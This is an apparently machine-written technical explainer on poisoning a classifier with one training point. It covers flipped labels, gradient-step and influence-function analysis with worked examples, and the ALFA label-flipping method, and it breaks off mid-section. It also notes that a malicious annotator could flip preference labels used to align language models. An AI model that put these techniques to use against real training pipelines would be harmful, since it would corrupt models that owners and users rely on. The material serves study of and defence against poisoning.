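# Single-instance data poisoning: the flipped-label attack, the direct gradient method and the power of one training point

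## Poisoned training data and what "one poisoned point" means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker supplies bad examples without altering the model directly, and the model is damaged when its owner trains it on them. Most poisoning attacks need many bad examples, but a single-instance attack uses only one. Researchers developed the main methods between 2012 and 2022, mostly on image classifiers that are small by current standards.

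Suppose a program reads handwritten digits, and its owner keeps updating it after release. Someone submits a clear picture of a 5 with the label 6. The program updates itself on that one picture and then misreads other pictures too. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, used a 5 labelled 6 to illustrate their attack on a network that recognised 96.82% of digits correctly. One update on a poisoned point they had not yet optimised lowered accuracy to about 70%. They considered this far too weak, and most of their work went into making the point more damaging.

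In that experiment, the update contained one poisoned example and no clean data. How alarming the fall is depends on how much clean data went into the same update.

### Terms

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. In training, each example comes with a label, the class it supposedly belongs to. The classifiers here are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of adjustable numbers called weights. For each class $k$ the network computes a score, or logit, $f_k$, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

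$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the label. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the label $y$. Suppose a network gives a picture of a 5 a probability of 0.99 for "5" and 0.001 for "6". The loss is about 0.01 if the picture is labeled 5, and about 6.9 if the same picture is labeled 6.

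Training lowers the loss by small corrections to the weights. The gradient is the list of slopes that tells how the loss $L$ would change with each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights $w$ against it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha \nabla_w L$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The algorithm normally averages the gradient over a batch, a small group of examples, before each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 60,000 training pictures and batches of 128, an epoch takes 469 steps.

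A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. A gradient step shifts the boundary, and any input that ends up on the other side changes predicted class. The model uses the same weights for every input, so a step taken for one picture can also change how it classifies others.

Owners often start from a pretrained network instead of training one from scratch. In transfer learning they retrain only its last layer and freeze the rest, while in end-to-end training every layer may change. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022), the other main study of the one-point update, uses end-to-end training from pretrained weights.

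The experiments repeatedly use the same few public image sets. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, such as airplane, deer, frog and truck, but its pictures are in colour and each consists of 3,072 numbers. The version of ImageNet from the 2012 recognition contest has photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Two optimisations, one inside the other

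The attacker and the owner of the model want opposite things from the same training run. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, treat this as a zero-sum game: the defender picks the weights that minimise training loss, and the attacker, who moves first, picks poisoned data so that those weights turn out as bad as possible. Zhao and Lao write the problem for a whole set of poisoned data. For a single point with input $x_p$ and label $y_p$ it becomes

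$$\max_{x_p} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{val}}} L(\theta^*; x, y)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{tr}}\cup\{(x_p,y_p)\}} L(\theta; x, y)$$

Here $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training data, $D_{\text{val}}$ is a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the harm, and $\theta^*$ denotes the trained weights. The lower line is the defender's problem, which is nested inside the attacker's problem on the upper line.

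$x_p$ does not appear in the upper sum and affects the result only through $\theta^*$. To find out whether a slightly darker pixel would improve the attack, the attacker has to retrain the model with that pixel or estimate how the trained weights would respond. Koh and colleagues point out that such bilevel problems are in general intractable to solve exactly, so practical attacks approximate the solution. The label can't change by small amounts, so it has no gradient to follow, and attackers usually fix it at the start and optimise only the input.

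Yang and colleagues cut the inner problem down to a single gradient step on the poisoned point:

$$w^{(p)} = w^{(o)} - \alpha \frac{\partial L_p^{(o)}}{\partial w^{(o)}}$$

where $w^{(o)}$ are the original weights, $w^{(p)}$ the poisoned ones, and $L_p^{(o)}$ the loss of the original model on the poisoned point. That makes an attack cheap to try out. It also removes $D_{\text{tr}}$ from the defender's side: the clean data no longer pull the weights back. The same gap runs through the work of Zhao and Lao. Their general formula has the clean training data in the inner sum, while their single-instance experiment trains on the poisoned point alone. The formula describes a harder job for the attacker than that experiment does.

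### Three settings that share a name

In the sole-point setting, the owner takes a trained model and updates it on the poisoned point alone for one or more steps, so that point supplies the entire gradient of every step. Yang and colleagues call this the "single poisoning attack". The amount of training on the point varies a lot. The formula of Yang and colleagues has one step, whereas Zhao and Lao report results after 20 and 50 epochs.

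The real systems closest to this are ones that keep learning after release. Yang and colleagues consider embedded devices that retrain on the data they collect, and mention speech recognition, text-to-speech and audio sensing on mobile hardware. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes another case in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on operating data because the monitored signals drift over time, and an attacker who can imitate a corrupted sensor can feed the detector poisoned data during retraining. But a system that takes a full step on each new example, with no older data mixed in, would be an extreme design. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken their attack.

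In the added-point setting, the poisoned point joins $n$ clean examples and the owner trains on all of them. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting. If one poisoned image is added to the 60,000 in MNIST and the model trains in batches of 128, the image appears in one of the 469 steps per epoch and supplies 1/128 of that step's gradient. It makes up about one part in 60,000 of the epoch, compared with all of it in the sole-point setting. A result in one setting therefore does not establish the same result in the other.

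Scraped data resemble the added-point setting. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (a different Zhao), lists web scraping, open datasets and third-party data vendors as ways in for poisoned data. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Placing a single example is easier than that.

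The attacker may also alter an example that is already in the training set. NIST treats inserting and modifying samples as the same capability, but modifying a sample also removes the original. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) has the attacker perturb and relabel a random fraction $\rho$ of the training images. With $\rho = 1/n$, the attacker would change one image, and the set would stay the same size but lose one correct example. In a class with thousands of images, that loss would hardly matter, and the attack should behave much like adding a point. In a class with five images, the loss could itself contribute to the attack's effect. Someone with write access to a shared dataset could carry out such an attack, and so could the owner of a web page that a crawler revisits.

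### What the attacker wants

In the nested problem above, the attacker maximises the total loss on clean data. This is an availability attack, which aims to make the model wrong so often that it becomes useless. Attacks with other aims change only the attacker's half of the problem.

An attacker who wants to push predictions towards a chosen class minimises the model's loss on clean inputs whose true labels have been replaced with that class. Zhao and Lao give the example of a military image classifier that mistakes birds and planes for missiles. This attack also lowers accuracy as a side effect, so you can't tell from accuracy alone which attack took place. If ten digits are equally common, for example, a model that always outputs "4" and a model that guesses at random are both right about 10% of the time.

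The attacker may instead want the model to get a single target input wrong, such as one particular picture. The sum over clean data then shrinks to one term, usually with a constraint that the model's other predictions stay the same. This is the hardest of these attacks to notice because the accuracy the owner measures barely changes.

Zhao and Lao also study an aim between these, which is to ruin a model's accuracy on one class and spare the others. They use a set of images drawn from several classes rather than one image, because in their experiments poison from a single class affected the other classes too.

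In a backdoor attack, the attacker has to act twice. They first poison the training data, then add a pattern to the input at the time of use to trigger the wrong prediction. Peinemann and colleagues study attacks of this type.

The vocabulary is inconsistent, most of all the word "target". In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the target is the class whose label the altered images receive. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues (2020) call an attack targeted if it changes the classification of an unmodified test image. Zhao and Lao apply "targeted" both to the class that gains predictions and to the class that loses them. Yang and colleagues use "target model" for the network under attack. NIST uses "target class" in some passages and "targeted samples" in others.

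"Single-instance" also has two meanings. Zhao and Lao use it for attacks that insert one poisoned training point. The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses it for attacks that affect one test sample, however many poisoned examples they use. By the survey's definition, an attack with a hundred poisoned images aimed at one photograph is single-instance, but the mislabelled 5 that disrupts a digit reader's predictions in general is not. The survey classes the method of Yang and colleagues as "broad-scope". Below, "target input" means one test input, "chosen class" means the class that the attacker wants predictions to move towards, and "single-instance" refers to the number of poisoned training points.

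### Copies, and a point in every batch

Suppose the attacker submits the same mislabelled picture a thousand times. Is that one poisoned point?

In the sole-point setting, duplicating the poisoned point makes little difference. A batch of a hundred identical examples has the same average gradient as one of them, so the training step is the same. If the copies don't fit in one batch, they add steps, much as extra epochs would. Zhao and Lao tried 100 and 500 copies in the appendix to their preprint, *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020), and the attack did not get stronger.

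Once clean data are present, the number of copies matters, because each copy takes weight from the clean examples. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, show this on a toy problem called XOR. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and the label records whether exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. They trained a small network on 1,000 such points, then took one more gradient step on data plus a single mislabelled point, repeated until it made up a given share of the total. At a share of 10%, or roughly 110 copies, the most damaging choice of point brought the network close to random guessing in that one step.

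A theorem by Koh and colleagues strengthens the case against counting only distinct points. It covers two linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, in two-class tasks. If a set of poisoned points drives such a model to particular weights, then under mild conditions on which points the attacker may use, a set of the same size or smaller reaches exactly the same weights with only two distinct points, one per class, each repeated as often as needed (the theorem allows fractional copies). If only distinct points counted, any poisoning attack on these models, however large, could be recast as a two-point attack, and the count would no longer reflect how much of the data the attacker controls. Each copy therefore has to count as a point in the added-point setting.

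An attacker can get the same extra weight less obviously by placing one point in every batch. In the MNIST example, a point that appears in all 469 batches has the influence of about 469 copies, although the dataset may list it only once. A data supplier cannot normally arrange this, because the training algorithm shuffles the examples and draws the batches. The attacker would have to interfere with the training code or submit a copy for each batch. If the owner computes every step on the full dataset, every point is already in every batch, so the attacker gains no extra weight. NIST describes a published attack, StingRay, that adds poisoned samples to each small batch, and notes that it requires control of a large fraction of the training set.

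Bouaziz and colleagues go further in their main experiments, where the attacker knows the current weights at every step, computes new poison to suit them, and adds it to the batch. At 1% contamination, equivalent to one point in a batch of a hundred, three of four training runs on CIFAR-10 broke down under plain gradient descent. The result is impressive, but the attack is not single-instance poisoning in any useful sense, because the attacker supplies thousands of different points over a training run, each made with fresh knowledge of the model.

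One poisoned point is a single training record that appears once in the training data and that the owner's algorithm handles like any other. The algorithm may take repeated steps on it, since ordinary training also returns to each example in every epoch, but a report of a sole-point attack is not very informative without the number of steps and the learning rate.

### What the attacker knows and controls

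The two studies that define the single-point setting assume that the attacker has considerable advantages. Zhao and Lao describe a standard and a stricter version of their attacker.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhao and Lao, standard | Zhao and Lao, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the network | known | known | known |
| Weights before the attack | known exactly | known | known |
| Learning algorithm and its settings | needed to simulate the update | known | unknown |
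| Clean training data | available | known | unknown |
| Label of the poisoned point | attacker sets it | attacker sets it | attacker sets it |
| Direct changes to the weights | no | no | no |

Yang and colleagues also give the attacker a validation set for testing each version of the point. NIST calls an attack with this kind of full knowledge white-box. Such attacks show the worst case and are not meant to predict what real attackers can do. The strict version is gray-box because the attacker knows the model and its weights but not the training data.

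The strict version is more realistic before the owner retrains the model. Anyone can download a popular pretrained network, so an attacker can have the same weights as the owner. Once a phone has retrained its copy on a few weeks of its user's speech, the new weights exist only on that phone, and a poisoned point computed for the public weights may work poorly on them.

The flipped-label attack, a one-point attack that puts a wrong label on an ordinary picture, can work without the model's weights. The attacker in Peinemann and colleagues' work knows none of the clean training examples. For a linear classifier, this attacker uses the number of training examples, a bound on the size of the inputs, the range of the model's outputs, and the type of model and training procedure.

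In all three columns, the attacker can also set the label, which isn't possible in some systems. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process. The attacker can't flip the label there, as in labelling a 5 as a 6, and has to make a clean-label attack, in which the label looks correct and only the input has been altered.

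## How one training step changes other predictions

A digit classifier uses the same weights for every picture, so anyone who knows the weights can work out how one training step on a 5 labelled 6 changes the prediction for any other picture. The calculation uses how far the step moves each weight and how strongly the other picture's score depends on that weight.

### The first-order rule

Write $f(x)$ for the score that a model gives to an input $x$. If the weights $w$ move by a small amount $\Delta w$, the score changes by about $\nabla_w f(x) \cdot \Delta w$. The dot stands for the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A gradient step on the poisoned point $(x_p, y_p)$ moves the weights by $-\eta \nabla_w L(x_p, y_p)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (written $\alpha$ above). Combining the two gives

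$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w L(x_p, y_p)$$

The score falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, rises if they point in opposite directions, and stays the same if they are perpendicular.

The loss depends on the weights only through the score, which makes the rule easier to read. Take a model with two classes and a single score, where a score above zero means the positive class and $p$ is the probability the model gives to that class. Let $y_p$ be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then $(p - y_p)\nabla_w f(x_p)$, and the rule becomes

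$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta \,(p - y_p)\; \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_p)$$

A training step on the poisoned point changes the model's prediction for another input by the product of the step size, the gap between the model's prediction for the poisoned point and its poisoned label, and the similarity of the two inputs.

Similarity here measures how much a training step that changes a network's output for one input would also change its output for another, as in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021). It depends on the network and its current weights. Two photographs that look alike to a person can score low on this measure, and an attacker who computes a poisoned point for the wrong weights is using the wrong similarities.

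### A worked example

For example, a logistic model with weights $w = (2, 0)$ and no bias gives an input $(x_1, x_2)$ the score $f = 2x_1 + 0x_2$. The probability of the positive class is then $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$.

The attacker submits the point $(1, 1)$ with a negative label. The model gives it a score of 2, hence $p = 0.881$, and since the label is 0 the gap is also 0.881. In a linear model the gradient of the score is simply the input, so the loss gradient is $0.881 \times (1, 1)$. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become

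$$(2, 0) - (0.881, 0.881) = (1.119, -0.881)$$

The input $(0.5, 1)$ had a score of 1.0. Its similarity to the poisoned point is $0.5 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 1.5$, so its score falls by $0.881 \times 1.5 = 1.321$ to −0.321, which changes its predicted class. The input $(1, -0.5)$ has a similarity of only 0.5, so its score falls from 2.0 to 1.560 and its predicted class stays the same.

| Input | Similarity to (1, 1) | Score before | After one step, η = 1 | After one step, η = 0.1 |
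|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1.000 | −0.321 | 0.868 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 2.000 | 1.560 | 1.956 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| (1, 1), the poisoned point | 2 | 2.000 | 0.238 | 1.824 |

After the large step, the model still gives the poisoned point a positive score, 0.238, so it has not learned the false label. The prediction for $(0.5, 1)$ has flipped, however, because that input started closer to the decision boundary. Whether a model has memorised a poisoned label is therefore a poor test of whether the point did damage.

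With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the score of $(0.5, 1)$ by only 0.132, and the input keeps its class. Its class changes after nine such steps. Ten steps add up to the same total step size as the single large one, but they bring the score to −0.155 instead of −0.321, because the gap shrinks from 0.881 to 0.643 by the tenth step as the model begins to fit the false label. The shrinking gap also makes the class of $(1, -0.5)$ harder to change. Even at a learning rate of 1, the owner would have to take about 200 steps on the poisoned point to change that input's class. No number of steps would affect $(1, -1)$, because every step moves the weights along the direction $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to it.

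### Why a wrong label gives a large gradient

With more than two classes, the gap is a list with one entry per class. Each entry is the predicted probability for that class, with 1 subtracted if the label names that class. In the earlier example, a network shown a picture of a 5 gives a probability of 0.99 for "5" and 0.001 for "6". With the correct label, the entry for "5" is −0.01 and all the others are close to zero. With the label 6, the entry for "5" is 0.99 and the entry for "6" is −0.999, which makes the gap more than a hundred times as long when measured as a vector. A well-trained model changes very little when trained on another correct example, so a single mislabeled one can have a much larger effect by comparison.

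The step raises the score for "6", lowers the score for "5", and barely changes the other eight. The attacker can therefore choose which digit the predictions shift toward by choosing the label.

No entry in the gap can exceed 1 in size, however, while the loss can grow without limit. Suppose the network had given "6" a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The loss would double, from 6.9 to 13.8, but the gap's entry for "6" would only go from −0.999 to −0.999999. Once an attacker has flipped the label on a confidently classified picture, choosing an even less plausible label would therefore add almost nothing. Because the owner sets the step size, the attacker can increase the effect much further only through the picture itself, which changes the similarity term.

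Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on how training on one example changes predictions for others, writes the many-class rule for log-probabilities:

$$\Delta \log p(x) \approx -\eta\; A(x)\; K(x, x_p)\; \big(p(x_p) - e_{y_p}\big)$$

The bracketed term is the gap, where $e_{y_p}$ is a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. $K$ is a matrix of inner products between score gradients, one for each pair of classes. $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by the current probabilities. This subtraction is needed because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so raising all ten by the same amount would not change any prediction.

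### How the change spreads over a class

The last layer of a network usually computes the score for class $k$ from a list of features $h(x)$, which the earlier layers extract from the picture, and adds a bias $b_k$, a number that is the same for every input. If the owner trains only this layer, a single step changes the scores by exactly

$$\Delta f_k(x) = -\eta\, g_k \,\big(h(x) \cdot h(x_p) + 1\big)$$

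where $g_k$ is the gap's entry for class $k$. The 1 comes from the bias. Charpiat and colleagues treat a bias as an ordinary weight attached to a feature that always equals 1, and every pair of inputs has that feature in common.

In many networks the features cannot be negative, so the bracket is at least 1 for every picture. A step on the 5 labelled 6 then raises the "6" score and lowers the "5" score for all of them. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bias alone adds about 0.1 to every "6" score. The scores change more for pictures that share features with the poisoned one, and for a trained digit classifier those are mostly other 5s. At equal similarity, the step also harms 5s the most, because it lowers the score of their correct class as well as raising the "6" score. The correct class's lead over "6" therefore shrinks about twice as much for a 5 as for an equally similar picture of a 0.

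A bias makes a large difference in the small example too. Adding a bias that starts at zero to the logistic model raises every similarity by 1. If the step is repeated with a learning rate of 1, the score of $(0.5, 1)$ falls to −1.202, and that of $(1, -0.5)$ falls to 0.679 instead of 1.560. The score of $(1, -1)$, which did not change without the bias, falls by 0.881.

When the earlier layers also train, they add their own similarity terms. Charpiat and colleagues show that in a fully connected network, the inner product becomes a sum over all the internal activations that two inputs share, each weighted by how strongly it affects the output. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so the comparison uses activations summed over positions. Two pictures can therefore count as similar because they contain the same pattern in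 different places.

Ren demonstrates the effect on MNIST with one update on a picture of a 4, at a learning rate large enough to make the differences visible. The update raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9 but hardly changed it for a 0. Although the training label was correct, the step pushed the 9 towards the wrong class because the network's gradients for 4s and 9s overlap. A wrong label acts through the same overlap, but the gap between the network's prediction and the label is much larger.

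The same kind of analysis works for language models. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) broke fine-tuning down into individual training steps and followed how learning one response changed the probability of others. They hypothesize that this effect may explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from the response it learned for question B. This is the same kind of effect as in the digit example, where training on a 4 changed the prediction for a 9.

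### From one step to many

If an owner takes many steps, the gap and the similarities both change. The gap changes more predictably, since it shrinks as the model fits the label. Ren tracked the similarities in a network on MNIST over about a thousand epochs. After roughly 30 messy epochs, their size still changed a lot, but their ranking was fairly stable: 4s stayed close to 9s, and 5s to 8s. An attacker who plans several steps ahead can therefore have some confidence, at least about which classes will suffer most.

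Ren also tracked the network's predictions for mislabelled examples as it trained on them alongside clean ones. The artificial data formed three overlapping clusters of points, and the hardest examples lay near the centre of one cluster but carried another cluster's label. The prediction for such an example first moved towards its true class and later towards the false label.

Early in training, every example has a large gap between the model's prediction and its label, and the many correctly labelled neighbours outweigh the one mislabelled example. As the network learns the neighbours, their gaps close and their gradients shrink. The mislabelled example still has a large gap, so its gradient begins to dominate. A long training run, which improves accuracy on the training set, therefore also gives the model more time to fit the poisoned label. If this begins to spoil the predictions for the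 neighbours, their gaps widen again and their gradients counteract the change.

### A model retrained to its optimum

Suppose now that the owner trains until no small change to the weights would lower the total loss. The influence function estimates how the trained weights would change if one training point counted slightly more. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this tool from statistics into modern machine learning.

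Let $R(w)$ be the average loss on $n$ clean examples and $\hat w$ the weights that minimise it. Add the poisoned point $z_p = (x_p, y_p)$ with a small weight $\epsilon$, so that the owner now minimises $R(w) + \epsilon L(z_p, w)$. At the new minimum, $\hat w + \Delta w$, the slope must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat w + \Delta w) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_p, \hat w + \Delta w) = 0$$

The slope of $R$ was zero at $\hat w$. A short distance away it is about $H \Delta w$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The poisoned point's own gradient changes little over that distance. What is left is $H \Delta w \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z_p, \hat w)$. Adding one point to $n$ others corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/n$, so

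$$\Delta w \approx -\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_p, \hat w)$$

and the loss on a test input $z_t$ changes by

$$\Delta L(z_t) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_t, \hat w)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_p, \hat w)$$

This is close to the one-step rule, with $1/n$ in place of the learning rate and the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the clean data fix a weight firmly, moving it raises the loss on those data steeply, so the curvature is high and the inverse is small. In a direction that the clean data barely constrain, the loss is nearly flat and one point can shift the weights a long way.

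For logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$, they write the formula out. Leaving aside the $1/n$, the influence of a training point $(x, y)$ on the loss at a test point $(x_t, y_t)$ is

$$-\,y_t\, y \;\sigma(-y_t \hat w^\top x_t)\; \sigma(-y\, \hat w^\top x)\; x_t^\top H^{-1} x, \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\hat w^\top x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, which equals the gap between its prediction and the given label. It is 0.881 for the poisoned point $(1, 1)$, but about 0.0025, or roughly 350 times smaller, for a correctly labelled point with a score of 6 on the right side. This difference is why high-loss outliers can dominate a trained model.

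To see the effect of the Hessian, suppose that $(2, 0)$ is the optimum for 10,000 clean examples that vary a lot along the first axis and very little along the second. Let the Hessian $H$ be diagonal, with entries 0.1 and 0.001. Adding the poisoned point then moves the first weight by −0.0009 and the second by −0.088, although its gradient is equally large in both. The score of $(0.5, 1)$ falls by 0.089. If the data had varied as much along the second axis as along the first, so that both entries were 0.1, the score would have fallen by 0.0013, about 67 times less. The score of $(1, -0.5)$, which fell in every one-step version of the example, now rises by 0.043. A training point that seems to harm a prediction after one step can therefore help it after full retraining, and vice versa.

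With real data too, a training example can hurt the prediction on a test example with the same label. Koh and Liang trained a logistic model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so if the influence calculation left out the Hessian, every training 7 would appear to help the model classify a test 7, and every training 1 would appear to hurt. When they included the Hessian, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

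Koh and Liang's clearest example of a direction in which the training data vary little comes from hospital records. They trained a logistic model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted, after removing all but four of the children under ten. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Koh and Liang picked one of these misclassified children at random and computed every training patient's influence on that prediction. Each of the four children in the training set was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient, because almost nothing else in the data constrained the weight for being a child. Koh and Liang also used influence functions to alter training images so that a model would misclassify a chosen test image.

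*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) analyses linear models with about as many weights as examples and suggests that influential points lie, on average, near the decision boundary. This need not contradict the point about outliers, because the paper's main setting has no label errors. A correctly labelled point far from the boundary usually has almost no gap and hence little pull, but if the same point is mislabelled, its gap is close to the maximum.

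Cui also observes that when a model has far fewer weights than training examples, a point's influence converges to a value that depends only on that point. When the two numbers are comparable, the influence also depends on all the other training examples, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict. An attacker needs only the model's weights to apply the one-step rule, but predicting the result of retraining also requires the Hessian, and therefore some knowledge of the clean data or a good substitute for it.

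### Where the estimates fail

Both formulas are linear approximations around the current weights. For a linear model, the one-step rule predicts the score exactly at any step size. In a network, weights multiply one another, so the score is not linear in the weights and the rule is only approximate.

The smallest possible case has one input and two weights in sequence, with score $f(x) = abx$, where $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The model is trained on $x = 1$ with a negative label, so the score is 2 and the gap is 0.881, as before. At a learning rate of 0.1, the rule predicts that the score will fall by 0.440, and it actually falls by 0.425. At a learning rate of 1, the predicted fall is 4.40 and the actual fall is 2.85. The error grows roughly with the square of the step size, so Ren restricts the rule to small steps over short stretches of training. The rule is unreliable for an attack that needs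 one very large step, or dozens of epochs on a single point, but an attacker who knows the learning algorithm can still simulate the update.

Influence functions can be inaccurate even for logistic regression. They closely predicted the changes in loss when Koh and Liang removed single digits from a training set of 55,000 MNIST images and retrained, but that model had 7,840 weights, far fewer than its training examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, examined models in which the number of weights is closer to the number of examples, and found that influence functions typically underestimate the effect of removing data. In one experiment, they added a single mislabelled picture, such as an automobile with the label "Truck", to the training set of a logistic model that used features from a pretrained network. The standard influence function underestimated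 how much removing the picture would change the model's prediction for it.

The reason is that a training point contributes to the curvature as well as to the slope. Removing it also removes its own share of the resistance. For logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by multiplying the estimate by

$$\frac{1}{1 - h}, \qquad h = p(1-p)\; x^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}\, x$$

where $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average. The quantity $h$, called leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the curvature in the point's direction is the point's own. At $h = 0.01$ the correction is negligible, and at $h = 0.5$ it doubles the estimate. More data or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes it matter less. An attacker who starts from the clean model tends to make the opposite mistake. The gap shrinks as the weights move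 towards the poisoned label, so if the clean data keep up their resistance, the actual effect is smaller than the estimate.

Neural networks break the assumptions of the derivation, which needs weights at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Owners commonly stop training well before that. Koh and Liang tested a small convolutional network that had not converged, adding a little artificial curvature to make the Hessian invertible. For the 100 most influential points, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was still 0.86. This was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 weights, and they continued training from the existing weights after each removal, which avoids much of the randomness of a fresh start. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, also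 got sensible results with the language model BERT. Removing the most supportive examples lowered its confidence in its predictions about film reviews by 6.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random examples. But they removed a tenth of the training data each time, so this is weak evidence about single points.

The newest test, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), gave less favourable results. The researchers trained GPT-2-type language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence estimates identified those sentences as the source of what the full model had learned. For one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples were of the right kind. For facts, the best figure was 35%. The weakest of the three methods left out the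 Hessian and compared only gradients, much as the one-step rule does. That fits the theory, since these models were trained for a long time on a whole dataset, where the resistance of the other data matters. Most of the remaining top-ranked examples for grammar were indirectly relevant, so the estimates are informative, but they are much less useful for finding out what one particular example did.

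Randomness in training also makes that question harder. Two training runs on identical data end with different weights if they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained a small network on data about concrete, leaving out one example each time. The differences between runs were much larger than the effect of the missing example, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. The correlation became clear only after averaging over a very large number of runs.

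Few experimenters have the computing resources to do that for a large model. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check on the smallest GPT-2, trained on only 1,024 short sequences. With 50 removed examples and 50 random seeds, it took 2,550 training runs. The examples in these two experiments were ordinary. A poisoned point has an unusually large gap by design, so its effect may be easier to detect above the noise, but one poisoned run and one clean run are not enough to establish that in a network trained from scratch.

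## The flipped-label attack

In the flipped-label attack, the attacker takes an ordinary input $x$ of class $y$, leaves it unchanged, and gives it a wrong label $y_p \neq y$, as with the 5 labelled 6. The owner then trains on the pair $(x, y_p)$. In the sole-point setting, each update is an ordinary gradient step on that pair.

The owner's algorithm computes the step, so the attacker doesn't need to compute anything or know the weights. Zhao and Lao describe the attack as the most straightforward way to push predictions towards a chosen class. Yang and colleagues' direct gradient method also starts with a training picture whose label has been changed, but then alters the picture as well.

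Some attackers can change only the labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, give the examples of a compromised labelling tool, an insider at a data provider and a group of crowd workers. Language models are similarly vulnerable because developers train them on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, argue that the most realistic attacker in this setting is a malicious annotator, who can reverse a judgement but cannot change the question or the answers.

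The single-point flipped-label attack needs no optimisation. Researchers usually trace label flipping to *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012), but this can mislead because the paper's algorithm, ALFA, solves the harder problem of selecting a whole set of labels to flip.

### How ALFA selects labels

ALFA attacks support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The hinge loss of a point $x$ with label $y$ is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which is zero when $y f(x)$ is at least 1 and grows linearly as $y f(x)$ falls below 1. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights. An SVM can also learn curved boundaries if it uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The RBF kernel gives neighbouring points a similarity close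 to 1 and distant points a similarity close to 0.

The attacker has a budget $C$, and flipping label $i$ costs $c_i$. Let $z_i = 1$ if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $f_z$ be the classifier that the defender obtains by training on the result. The attacker wants

$$\max_{z \in \{0,1\}^n} \sum_{(x,y)\in T} V\big(y, f_z(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i z_i \le C$$

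where $V$ is the loss and $T$ a test set. In the experiments every flip costs 1, so $C$ is the number of labels the attacker may change.

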